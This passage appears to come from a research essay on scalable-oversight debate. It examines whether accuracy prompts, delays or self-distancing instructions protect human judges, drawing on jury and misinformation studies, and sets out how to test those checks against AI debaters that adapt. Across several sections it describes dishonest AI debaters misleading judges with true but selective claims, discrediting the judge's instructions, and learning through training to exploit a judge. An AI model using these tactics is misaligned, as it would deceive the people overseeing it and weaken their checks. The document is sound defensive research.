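The best reason to keep some form of prompt comes from research on repetition. People tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and a debater can exploit this by repeating "ten lives" in every turn. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) found the effect in people who review problematic posts for a living. In one experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting some headlines were, then judged the accuracy of those and new headlines. They called 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, and 45.3% of the new ones. In another experiment, with 239 moderators, repetition did not make false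 headlines more believable if the moderators had rated accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them.

This suggests prompting the judge while the arguments are coming in, and asking for a rating instead of just giving a reminder. General warnings that some claims may be false don't seem to be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference between studies with and without such warnings, whether the warnings came before people first saw the claims or before they judged them. But a rating protects only against claims that the judge can recognise as doubtful, and the claim about ten lives is true of the pilot.

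### Outrage and the wish to be accurate

Accuracy prompts are meant for people who want to be accurate but aren't thinking about it. Outrage may give people a different aim. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examined more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. Links from sources known for misinformation drew more outrage than links from trustworthy ones, and posts that drew more outrage were shared more.

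The researchers then ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had rated true or false. In the first, 730 people were more willing to share headlines chosen to provoke outrage, whether or not they were true. In the second, 745 other people rated the headlines' accuracy, and outrage had no significant effect on how well they told true from false. So people may share an outrageous falsehood that they could have recognised as false.

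One explanation is that people can have reasons for sharing a story that have little to do with its truth, such as showing loyalty or taking a moral stand. McLoughlin and colleagues speculate that somebody caught sharing a false story can say that it would be outrageous if it were true. In Kellogg Insight's *Feeling Outraged?* (2024), Brady adds that outrage leads people to think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of a political group. Reminding such people about accuracy may achieve little, because they already know it is in question and are pursuing something else. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Self-certification* that people will share posts they acknowledge to be false, which weakens any method that relies on getting them to think about the truth first.

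McLoughlin and colleagues didn't test accuracy prompts, however, and their results leave much uncertain about how outrage affects verdicts. The second experiment is mildly reassuring, since rating accuracy is closer to judging than sharing is, but its estimate is imprecise. The average gap between ratings of true and false headlines was 0.65, and the 95% confidence interval for outrage's effect on that gap ran from −0.38 to 0.68, so outrage could have made people noticeably worse or better at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants also rated single headlines without anyone arguing with them.

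A judge who votes in private has no audience to impress, which removes one motive for ignoring the truth. The motive may return if the health service publishes each judge's vote. Even a private vote can express a moral commitment, though. A judge who knows that the programme would save a hundred people may still vote for the drug because voting for the programme would feel like abandoning the children.

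In the Facebook data, people more often shared links without opening them when the links drew more angry reactions. The same was true of other emotional reactions, so the pattern may not be specific to anger. If an angry judge likewise votes without opening the budget papers, a prompt that only says "think about accuracy" could leave the judge confident in an unchecked figure.

### Claims that are true one by one

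A safeguard that catches only false statements can miss content that does more to change people's minds, as fact-checking on Facebook shows. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on 13,206 widely viewed links about COVID-19 vaccines. They estimated that unflagged content encouraging scepticism about the vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

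Much of the unflagged content was factually accurate. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the most-viewed link reported that a doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. The link received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

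The 46-fold difference in influence doesn't carry over to a debate. Unflagged content had more influence because far more people saw it, even though flagged content was more persuasive per view. A debate judge sees every argument, so reach makes no difference. But in both settings, a claim can pass a check for falsehood and still leave people with a false belief.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how persuasive an AI remains when it has to keep to the truth. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for it. Their belief rose by an average of 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points, and the share of its checkable claims that were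 clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The drop was partly because the restricted model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it followed its instructions, its effect was 64% of the original. Costello and colleagues think it achieved this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion.

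For a debater trained to win, 64% is the more relevant figure, because training would discourage arguing for the other side. Suppose an accuracy prompt stopped outright falsehoods from persuading human judges, and a debater switched to true claims that were 64% as persuasive. The prompt would then provide only 36% of the benefit measured in a test with an unaware debater, though that would still be worth having. The estimate is crude because the experiment restricted the AI rather than the person judging it, and included no opponent to supply the missing context.

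In the health-service debate, the debater for the drug could make three statements that all pass a check.

| Statement | What makes it true | What the judge also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "The screening saved ten lives." | The pilot prevented ten deaths | The pilot invited a tenth as many people as the full programme would |
| "The screening would cost £24 million a year." | This is the budget for the full programme | At the same cost per invitation, the pilot cost about £2.4 million |
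| "For the same money, the drug keeps forty children alive." | The drug costs £24 million a year | The full programme would prevent a hundred deaths a year |

A judge who puts these together will divide the full programme's cost of £24 million by the ten lives saved in the pilot, and conclude that the screening costs £2.4 million for each life saved. At £600,000 for each life saved, the drug then looks four times as good value. But the full programme would cost £240,000 for each life saved, so by this measure the screening is two and a half times as good value as the drug. Since the debater never stated the £2.4 million figure, the opponent can't quote it and call it false, and has to explain how the judge may have arrived at it.

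Checking the statements might even make matters worse. In another invented example, an honest debater's claims check out 95% of the time and a careless liar's 60% of the time. A judge who starts out 50% sure that a debater is honest checks three claims, and all three hold up. The odds of honesty rise by a factor of (0.95/0.60)³, or about 4, so the judge should be about 80% sure. But if a dishonest debater has learned to make only claims that check out, its claims hold up as often as an honest debater's, and the judge should still be at 50%.

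Rand suggests that people who write headlines should ask whether a headline is likely to give readers a false impression, as well as whether it is false. A prompt could ask the judge a similar question, such as "What do this side's claims, taken together, lead you to believe about the programme, and is that right?" *Combating misinformation*, a study of nine interventions with 33,233 Americans, offers some evidence that people can get better at spotting misleading claims. It included misleading headlines as well as false ones, and many of the interventions helped people distinguish both kinds from true headlines. The interventions worked through different psychological mechanisms, so this doesn't show that a reminder alone would be enough.

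### What "accurate" means when the dispute is about values

A judge can use the budget papers to determine the programme's yield, but not whether it is morally acceptable for a health service to stop treating children it is keeping alive. Even if moral claims are true or false in the same way as other claims, as some philosophers think, a reminder to think about accuracy doesn't give a judge a way to check them.

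A judge might respond to the prompt by focusing on whatever can be counted. This would favour the screening side, whose case rests mostly on numbers, over the drug side, whose case rests partly on a duty to existing patients. A tester might then mistake a shift towards screening for better accuracy, when the prompt had only changed which considerations judges took seriously. Another judge might treat a moral conviction as the most certain fact in the debate and become more confident in it. Lin and Pennycook mention critics who expect prompts to fail for posts that involve "sacred values", meaning values central to people's political identities. For some judges, the duty to keep treating a sick child may be similar.

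Narrowing the prompt to the factual premises would be better. It might read: "Before you decide, write down how many deaths a year the full programme would prevent, and where you found the figure. Whether the service owes more to its present patients is a separate question, and it is yours to answer." The first question is about the full programme rather than a debater's sentence, so the true statement about the pilot doesn't answer it. The tester can also mark the judge's answer.

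Separating facts from values takes some work, because debaters can mix them in a single word. "The service would abandon these children" combines a factual claim, that treatment would stop, with a judgement that stopping it would be a betrayal. A rough test is whether two people with opposite views on the duty to patients would agree on a claim after reading the same documents. They should agree that treatment would stop and that the children would die without it, but they may never agree on whether to call this abandonment. The prompt should ask about the two factual claims and leave the question of abandonment to the judge.

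A narrow prompt also directs the judge to check only the premises it names. If it asks for the number of deaths prevented, an adaptive debater may concede that the number is a hundred and mislead the judge about the cost instead. A designer who writes the prompt before the debate has to guess which facts will matter, and a debater that knows the wording can mislead the judge about a fact the prompt omits. Asking the judge to name the facts the verdict depends on would extend the check to more facts, but a judge who has been misled may not think to name the right ones.

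## When a debater attacks the instruction itself

A debater that finds no gap in a check's wording can try to talk the human judge out of following it. Suppose the protocol asks the judge in the health-service debate to imagine how someone in another country would see the dispute. The debater for the drug might answer that a call for calm favours whoever did wrong, and that the health service wrote the instruction because it wants its £24 million back. A judge who accepts this will ignore the check, and may become angrier than a judge who never had one. A debater could easily learn to do this, since critics trained on mathematics already demanded that the judge rule their way.

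The attack can work in three ways. It can provoke reactance, which is resistance to a perceived limit on one's freedom, so a judge who feels ordered to be calm may hold on to anger to stay independent. It can also make the judge distrust whoever wrote the instruction. The judge might follow the same words from a neutral author, but not from a health service with money at stake. Third, arguing over whether to set the children's suffering aside draws attention to it, even if the judge neither resents the instruction nor suspects its author.

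The closest evidence comes from courtrooms, where lawyers know much of what the court will tell jurors and can plan around it. The main experiments didn't include a lawyer who attacked the court's instructions, so they show how well instructions work when nobody is trying to discredit them.

### Telling jurors to ignore what they heard

American judges can tell jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence they have heard. Sklansky (2015) calls this an "instruction to disregard". *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect.

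Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, review mock-jury studies in which the instruction to disregard information worked completely, partly, not at all or in reverse. In a 1959 experiment where it backfired, thirty mock juries heard a recording of a trial over a car accident. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when he had some and nobody objected to their hearing about it. When there was an objection and the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. The experimenter, Dale Broeder, blamed the "fuss" for drawing attention to the insurance, but reactance would produce the same pattern.

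The reason for the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, students read about a man accused of killing his estranged wife and a neighbour. The evidence against him was weak, except in versions that included a police recording of him incriminating himself on the phone.

| What students learned about the phone call | Share who convicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
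| The judge admitted it as evidence | 79% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge told them to disregard it because the recording was inaudible | 24% |

The call raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points. The instruction about the warrant removed 24 of those points, and the one about the inaudible recording removed all 55. The students were evidently able to set the call aside when they thought it might mislead them, but many seem to have used it anyway when the only objection was to how the police had obtained it. The research blog Data Colada points out that this difference matters because nothing will help people who can't ignore information, but people who choose to use it might be persuaded not to.

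Even a good reason to disregard information may not undo its whole effect. In another experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was, out of ten. The average was 9.33 among those who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 among those who had heard a negative story. When the person who told the story added that it had been wrong to repeat it, the average was 6.71. When that person said the story was about somebody else, the average was 8.09, which recovers just over half of the loss.

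A designer could word a check on outrage as "The protocol requires you to set your anger aside", which is like the instruction about the warrant. Another option is "Angry readers can miss a mistake in the figures, so please look at them again". This is closer to the instruction about the recording because it appeals to the judge's own wish to get the answer right, and it should provoke less reactance. But the stated reason has to be true. If the designer exaggerates how badly anger distorts judgement, a debater can expose the exaggeration, and the judge will have good grounds for distrust.

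### Why feelings are harder to set aside

Instructions to disregard evidence seem to work worst when the evidence is emotional, as material that provokes outrage is. Edwards and Bryan (1997) found that such instructions could backfire with emotional evidence. According to Sherman and Kim's (2002) summary, emotional evidence continued to influence people's judgements more than less emotional evidence did after they were told to disregard it. Unusual evidence may also be hard to disregard. In two experiments by Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors were able to ignore inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but not when it was unusual.

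One explanation is that people must keep a thought in mind to check that they aren't thinking it. Students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Forgetting on purpose may not help either. Bjork and Bjork (2003) asked some people to forget a list of names that weren't famous and others to remember it. Those who had tried to forget were later more likely to mistake the names for famous ones. The names were hard for them to recall but still felt familiar, and they no longer remembered seeing them on the list.

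An instruction can also make a judge overcorrect. *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence* (1997) reports three experiments in which people told to ignore a piece of testimony were less inclined to find the defendant guilty if the testimony was strong than if it was weak. They had apparently guessed how much it was influencing them and corrected too far. A judge who tries to discount outrage could likewise undervalue a sound case for the children.

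A tester who sees an attack succeed can find out why by changing one feature of the instruction at a time. If the problem is reactance, rewording the order as an invitation should help. If it is distrust, attributing the instruction to a different author should help. If it is attention, it should help to remove any mention of anger or the children and ask only for the number of deaths the programme would prevent.

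Distrust can also protect the judge. In several mock-jury experiments, incriminating information had less effect, or none, on people who had reason to suspect the motives of whoever disclosed it. A designer could warn the judge that each debater gains by discrediting instructions that hurt its case. But the warning would weaken fair objections as well as unfair ones, so it is reasonable only if the debaters can raise their objections somewhere else.

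These results concern people. An AI judge may not resent an instruction, but a debater might still persuade it that the instruction is mistaken or doesn't apply, so tests with AI judges should include this attack too.

### Professional judges do somewhat better

A health service might hope to avoid the problem by hiring experienced judges. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 sitting American judges on hypothetical cases. Some read a case containing information the law required them to disregard, and others read the same case without it. Where the law was open to dispute, many of the judges decided for themselves whether to exclude the information, and the figures below for those cases include only judges who chose to exclude it.

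| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
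| A confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |
| What an unapproved search turned up | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |

The judges had trouble in most of the cases. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either case. Nobody knows why those two went better. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take constitutional rights more seriously than other rules, and suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. If so, asking a debate judge for written reasons that somebody else will check could help.

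Ten years later, the same researchers studied feelings directly in six experiments with about 1,800 judges (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015, *Heart Versus Head*). In one, a man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification card. When a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down a thief, 60% said it did. When he was a father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant, 44% said it did, although the act and the law were the same. The 16-point gap also means that most judges would have ruled the same way in both versions.

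Another experiment suggests a better kind of instruction. Judges decided whether a city could strip-search everybody it put in jail. When the person suing was a student arrested at a protest, 84% ruled against the city, compared with 50% when he was a violent robber. When the same people sued on behalf of everyone the policy affected, the figures were 65% and 51%. The gap shrank from 34 points to 14, though the reduction was only marginally significant. Nobody had told these judges to suppress anything, but the form of the case reminded them of the other people their ruling would affect.

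A protocol could do the same by asking the judge to state a rule for every expensive drug before applying it to this one. A debater would find this harder to attack than a call for calm, because it doesn't mention the judge's feelings. The debater could still object that a general rule misses what is special about these patients, and sometimes that will be right.

### Forbidding the appeal

Courts almost everywhere in the United States also restrict the advocate by forbidding "golden rule" arguments, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in a party's place. LexBlog explains that courts forbid these arguments because they invite jurors to depart from neutrality and decide from personal interest. In the standard version, which Blumberg (2024) quotes from a 1966 California case, a lawyer asks jurors to imagine being the injured person and set the damages accordingly. In the criminal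 version, a prosecutor asks them to imagine what the victim went through. Defendants can break the rule too, and the State Bar of Michigan gives the example of a lawyer who asks jurors whether they would want to be bankrupted by a big judgment.

The ban protects the same detachment that a self-distancing instruction tries to create. Because it limits what the lawyer may say, jurors have nothing to suppress and no order to resent. Lawyers may still argue with passion and vigor, and they needn't be polite.

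Lawyers have found ways to come close to a banned golden rule argument. In a California case, one told jurors, "Just think, you're at a job", and described a new boss who fires a good employee out of prejudice. According to Advocate's *The Golden Rule*, the state's supreme court allowed this in 2004 because the lawyer hadn't urged jurors to put themselves in his clients' position. Another approach is to present the defendant's conduct as a danger to the whole community, which lets jurors infer that they could be harmed too. FDCC (2017), an article for defence lawyers, argues that a plaintiffs' strategy known as the Reptile is a golden rule argument in disguise. That description comes from the strategy's opponents, and courts don't treat every appeal to the community as improper. Colorado courts may permit such an appeal in some circumstances, according to vLex.

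UTCLE lists Florida decisions that reversed verdicts even though the lawyers' appeals to jurors were indirect. In one, a lawyer had told jurors, among other remarks, that scars "are only tiny on somebody else's face". Courts elsewhere have criticised a lawyer's golden rule comments but upheld the award because the medical evidence supported it, as in a case reported by the American Association for Justice.

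A 2013 D.C. Circuit decision shows how poorly correction during a trial can work. A lawyer for employees suing the District of Columbia over their treatment at work kept making golden rule arguments in closing, even after the trial judge had upheld objections to them. The judge eventually told jurors not to consider the golden rule argument "asking you to place yourself in the position of the plaintiffs", but had to repeat the invitation to explain what they should ignore. The jury awarded $900,000, and the appeals court ordered a new trial, according to Midpage's *Caudle v. District of Columbia*.

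The ban has an exception. FDCC cites a 2016 federal decision that let a lawyer ask jurors to put themselves in the position of police officers accused of using unreasonable force. The jurors were deciding whether the officers were liable, not how much money to award. Knowing how a situation looked to someone helps in judging whether that person acted reasonably. Courts disagree about how far the exception extends, but it suggests that a debate protocol shouldn't ban every appeal to imagination. A judge deciding how much warning the families need before treatment stops may have to imagine being one of them.

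These rulings show that a list of forbidden phrases is easy to evade, and an AI debater could generate paraphrases faster than any court could rule on them. The rulings don't establish that the ban makes verdicts more accurate.

### When the debater is right

A debater that objects to an instruction may have a good point. Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court thought that passion could improve a judge's reasoning. He credited one of his best-known opinions to empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits, and described the ruling as correcting a system "whose abstract rationality had led it astray". Maroney's *Why Choose?*, a reply to the 2015 experiments, argues that the choice between heart and head is false. It accepts that liking or disliking someone can sway a ruling that should depend only on the law, but points out that we can learn little from this about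 emotion in general. Anger at a real wrong may lead a judge to notice something a calmer reader would miss, such as a budget plan's failure to provide for the families.

The debater for the drug can object more specifically to the instruction to imagine a stranger abroad, arguing that a health service owes something extra to patients already in its care. A stranger with no stake owes them nothing, so a judge who adopts that viewpoint has partly decided the moral question before weighing it. The objection is equally good whether or not the debater is honest. The designer could answer it by asking the judge to imagine someone who runs a health service abroad and has long-term patients. That person is still distant from the dispute but knows what it is like to have such a duty.

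The other checks can be slanted too. If the drug's funding ran out during a required wait, the delay would favour the screening side, and families would be right to call it unfair. An accuracy prompt can favour whichever side has more numbers to cite. When the health service writes the instructions, a judge has reason to look at them closely, even if they turn out to be fair.

### Telling a fair objection from an attempt to discredit

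It is more useful to ask what an objection claims and whether anyone can check it than to ask why the debater raised it, because a debater trained to win will object whenever that helps it win, whether or not the instruction is slanted. The objection "The outsider in this instruction has no patients" identifies a fault that the designer can examine and fix. "They want you calm because they are guilty" could be said of any instruction, so it gives the designer nothing to fix.

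The designer can test a complaint simply by offering the debater a better wording. A debater with a fair complaint should accept a version that removes the fault. If it rejects every version, it is probably trying to avoid any check at all. The designer can also have the same AI model argue the other side. If the model then claims that the same wording is biased in the opposite direction, at least one of the two complaints is wrong.

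The designer can measure the slant when the disputed facts are known. In this invented example, judges decide a set of disputes, and the side with the more emotional case is right in exactly half of them.

| | No instruction | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right when the emotional side is right | 70% | 68% | 50% |
| Judge is right when the emotional side is wrong | 50% | 64% | 72% |
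| Overall accuracy | 60% | 66% | 61% |
| Verdicts for the emotional side | 60% | 52% | 39% |

Instruction A mostly helps judges tell good emotional cases from bad ones. Instruction B biases them against emotional cases in general, so they choose the emotional side in only 39% of disputes when it deserves to win 50%. A debater would be right to say that B favours the unemotional side, even though B raises overall accuracy by one percentage point, but would have little basis for saying the same about A.

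No such table is possible for the moral part of the verdict, so the designer could instead show the wording to people who would keep funding the drug and people who wouldn't, without telling either group which side had objected. The objection is probably weak if both groups think the wording is fair, but if only one does, the wording needs more work.

### Hearing objections away from the judge

Objections to the instruction should go to somebody other than the judge, before the debate begins. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski recommend a similar division in courts, because a judge who rules on whether to exclude information has already seen it. They propose assigning two judges to each case, one to decide the merits and the other to handle everything else, and having them swap roles in the next case. Some of the judges they tested reached the same conclusion and wrote on the questionnaire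 that they would withdraw. The drawback of using two judges is that both have to learn the case.

A referee could send both debaters the proposed instruction, invite written objections and settle the wording. The judge would then see only the final version, perhaps with a note that both sides had a chance to object. If weakening the check helps a debater win, training will reward objections that persuade the referee, whether or not they are sound. The referee should therefore rely on measurements like those in the table wherever possible, and shouldn't be somebody whose budget depends on the verdict.

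Some faults in the instruction will appear only during the debate, such as when a prompt about deaths turns out to omit the cost that the verdict depends on. The debater should then write to the referee, who can correct the instruction for both sides. Keeping these messages from the judge has a drawback, since people are entitled to know about serious doubts over the instructions they follow. Publishing the objections and the referee's answers after the verdict would partly address this.

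In a written debate, unlike in a trial, the referee can read each turn before the judge does. If a debater attacks the instruction anyway, the referee can remove the passage and treat any specific complaint in it as an objection. If the judge has already read the passage, telling the judge to disregard it would repeat the courts' mistake. It is safer to show a new judge the debate with the passage removed, and with AI debaters this costs far less than a new trial.

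## Running a test with debaters that adapt

To test whether a check still works after debaters adapt to it, a designer has to fix the check and the pass mark, build the debates, prepare debaters of both kinds and randomly assign human judges to them. After measuring the results, the designer lets the debaters adapt again and repeats the measurement until a stopping rule chosen before the test is met.

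### Fixing the check and building the debates

The designer first writes down the exact wording of the instruction or the length of the wait, and when the judge receives it. None of this should change during the test, because a debater that has adapted to one wording hasn't necessarily adapted to another. The designer also has to set the pass mark before the test, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. For the health service, the pass mark might have two parts. Judges under the check must be more accurate against the adaptive debater than judges without it are against the unaware debater, and adaptation must remove no more than half of the apparent gain. Registering the plan publicly makes the pass mark harder to change. Liu and colleagues did this for the detective debates and listed their later departures from the plan.

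Each side should be dishonest in half of the debates. If the emotional side were always the dishonest one, a judge could get every verdict right by voting against emotion, and a check that only made people suspicious of emotion would pass the test. The tester can prevent this by writing two sets of budget papers for the fictional health service. In one, the full screening programme prevents a hundred deaths a year, and the debater for the drug misleads the judge by citing ten. In the other, it prevents ten, and the debater for the screening misleads the judge by citing an early forecast of a hundred. The speeches about the children can be almost identical in both. The tester should also run each version twice, with a different side speaking first each time, which makes four debates per dispute.

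The test needs disputes on which a check could improve judges' accuracy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that tests debate protocols, chose most of its problems from those its debater solved 5% to 60% of the time. Researchers could similarly run a pilot with human judges and drop disputes that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. The honest debater also has to know something the judge doesn't. In experiments on code and logic, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, which was the case for three of their five pairings of models. A test with a poorly informed honest debater could therefore make a good check look useless.

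### Four ways to make a debater adapt

Ordinary debates show only how a model argues before it has adapted. The easiest way to see how it adapts is to tell it about the check by adding a sentence to its prompt, such as "The judge will wait a day before deciding." For comparison, a debater that isn't told about the check should get a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the size of the judge's screen.

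It is better not to suggest a tactic to the debaters as well, because people can be wrong about what persuades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave AI models different instructions for persuading British adults about politics. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive.

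A debater that has only received instructions may follow them clumsily. When Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, early versions sometimes revealed this with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A tester should search the transcripts for such slips, because they would show the judge which debater is dishonest.

In best-of-N, the model writes N versions of an argument and the tester keeps the one the judge likes most. The judge works under the check when choosing the adaptive debater's arguments and without it when choosing the unaware debater's. Using the same model and the same N for both keeps the effort equal, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the check.

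Arcadia Alignment used a more elaborate version, in which an AI judge scored every branch of a tree with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A tester can use such a pool to calculate the effect of any smaller search without generating anything more. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), and the debater draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps solution r is (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. With n = 10, it keeps the best of all 50 solutions 18% of the time and one of the top ten 89% of the time.

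The full tree cost about $500 per question, mostly for the rebuttals. With only ten draws, the solver started exploiting the judge on programming problems, winning more often while its accuracy fell. Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average compared with using an unoptimised one. A tester could therefore begin with an honest opponent that is well instructed but not optimised, although the main experiments covered only 28 questions about code, puzzles and formal proofs.

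Prompt optimisation improves the debater's instructions rather than its individual arguments. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these prompts argued about short stories that the AI judge hadn't read, and each debater argued both sides of a question so that neither benefited from having the easier side. After each round, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest, except in a family of deliberately inept prompts, where they discarded the better half. This method suits a test of outrage because the tester can keep a family of emotional prompts in the search even while other families are winning. The prompts are also in plain language, so the tester can read what the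 debater has learned.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights after each batch of debates to make winning arguments more likely. It comes closest to how a debater would adapt in use, but it is the hardest method to run. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players. The unaware debater needs a separate training run of the same length, against a judge without the check.

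Every method except telling the debater needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so an AI judge has to replace them during the search. That judge should make the same mistakes people do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a substitute for programmers who were checking AI-written code. After observing that the programmers usually tried two or three simple tests, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available. The substitute's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as closely as one person's did with another's (0.63).

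A tester could likewise watch what people do after an accuracy prompt and have the AI judge imitate it. A delay is harder to imitate, but a tester could train a model to predict the verdicts that people give a day after reading a debate. Hackenburg and Tappin's team built a similar model, which predicted how much each reply would change a listener's mind, but they needed 56,283 conversations to do it.

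### Tactics the starting model would almost never produce

Best-of-N sampling can find only tactics that the model already uses occasionally. If a tactic appears in a fraction p of the model's arguments, the chance of seeing it at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If it appears once in 10,000 arguments, 50 samples give a 0.5% chance of seeing it, and a tester would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

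Training can reach such a tactic in stages. Suppose a critic opens by agreeing with the solver in 1 of every 100 debates, and turns against the solver at the end in 1 of every 100 of those. The combination appears once in 10,000 debates. If agreeing first already wins slightly more often, training makes it more common. Once the critic agrees first in half of its debates, the combination appears once in 200, and training can reward the combination too. If agreeing first gains nothing by itself, training may also miss the combination.

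Best-of-N sampling may reveal least about the best models. Hackenburg and Tappin's team generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that their model predicted would persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by an average of 2.32 percentage points, but that of leading commercial models by only 0.63. The researchers suggest that commercial models' replies vary less, which leaves fewer distinct options to choose from. Best-of-N sampling could therefore have a small effect even on a judge who is easy to mislead, because the replies were too similar.

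| Method | What changes | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the debater | One sentence of its instructions | Tactics found only by trial and error |
| Best-of-N | Which of N arguments the judge sees | Tactics much rarer than one in N, and habits that work on many questions |
| Prompt optimisation | All of its instructions | Tactics that no written instruction would call up |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Tactics that never come up in training, or that work on people but not on the AI judge |

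Human debaters could help find tactics that the model misses. According to AISI's research agenda, earlier OpenAI experiments with human participants showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A tester could pay a few skilled debaters to argue the dishonest side to judges who have been given the delay, self-distancing or accuracy prompt, then add the debaters' best ideas to the model's prompts.

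It makes sense to start with the methods that take little effort, because a failure is conclusive. If a debater that has only been told about the delay can defeat it, there is no need to train one to do so. A pass is much weaker evidence that the check works, so a check meant for use in training should also be tested against a trained debater.

### The groups to compare

The smallest useful test has four groups of human judges. Half of the judges work under the check and half don't, and within each half, some see the unaware debater and others see the adaptive one. A control for the check itself adds two more groups. These invented results show why the control is worth having.

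| Judge's condition | Unaware debater | Adaptive debater |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral wait or instruction | 62% | 62% |
| Check | 70% | 63% |

The real gain is three points. Any interruption would have produced two of them, and only the third depends on what the check asks of the judge. Without the middle row, the designer would credit all three to the check.

For a self-distancing instruction or an accuracy prompt, the neutral version can be an equally long request to think about something irrelevant, such as the page layout. For a delay, the control group can wait a day between signing up and reading the debate, then decide immediately. These judges also have to return for a second session, and some won't. If angry judges are less likely to return after a delay, the remaining judges will seem calmer even if waiting calmed nobody. The tester should compare how many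 judges drop out of each group, and could ask everyone to briefly rate their anger before the wait.

The top row helps the tester avoid a different mistake, which is to conclude that a debater has got around the check when it is simply a stronger debater. Suppose judges without a check had been right only 53% of the time against the adaptive debater. Their accuracy would then have fallen by seven points with or without the check, so the debater would simply be stronger. A debater can easily gain this kind of strength by writing more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite human debaters when it could write messages of about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Both debaters in a test should therefore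 have the same word limit, preferably the one the real protocol will use. The tester shouldn't also equalise the number of claims, because crowding the debate with claims may be how a debater gets around an accuracy prompt.

The honest opponent should also know about the check, or the test will give the dishonest debater an advantage it wouldn't have in real use. If neither debater may mention the check, judges in all three conditions can read the same transcripts, so only the check differs between them. However, an honest debater who has prepared for the check may argue a little worse when there is none, which would make the check look more effective than it is. A small extra group with no check and an honest opponent that doesn't know of one would show whether this happens.

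The tester should also let only the dishonest side adapt, because when both sides adapt, the harm to the judge's accuracy can be hidden. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on debates between copies of the same model and found that AI judges became more accurate. Reedi and colleagues also found that verdicts were more accurate with their more persuasive prompts, but they gave both sides the same prompt. Neither result shows how accurate a judge would be if only the dishonest side had improved.

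Random assignment makes patient or well-informed judges about equally likely to end up in any group. Each judge should see only one version of a dispute, because someone who has already read the correct figure would be hard to mislead with the wrong one.

### How many judgments the test needs

A test with too few judges may miss a serious loss. Suppose the true accuracy under the check is 70% against the unaware debater and 63% against the adaptive one. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of judgments needed in each group is then

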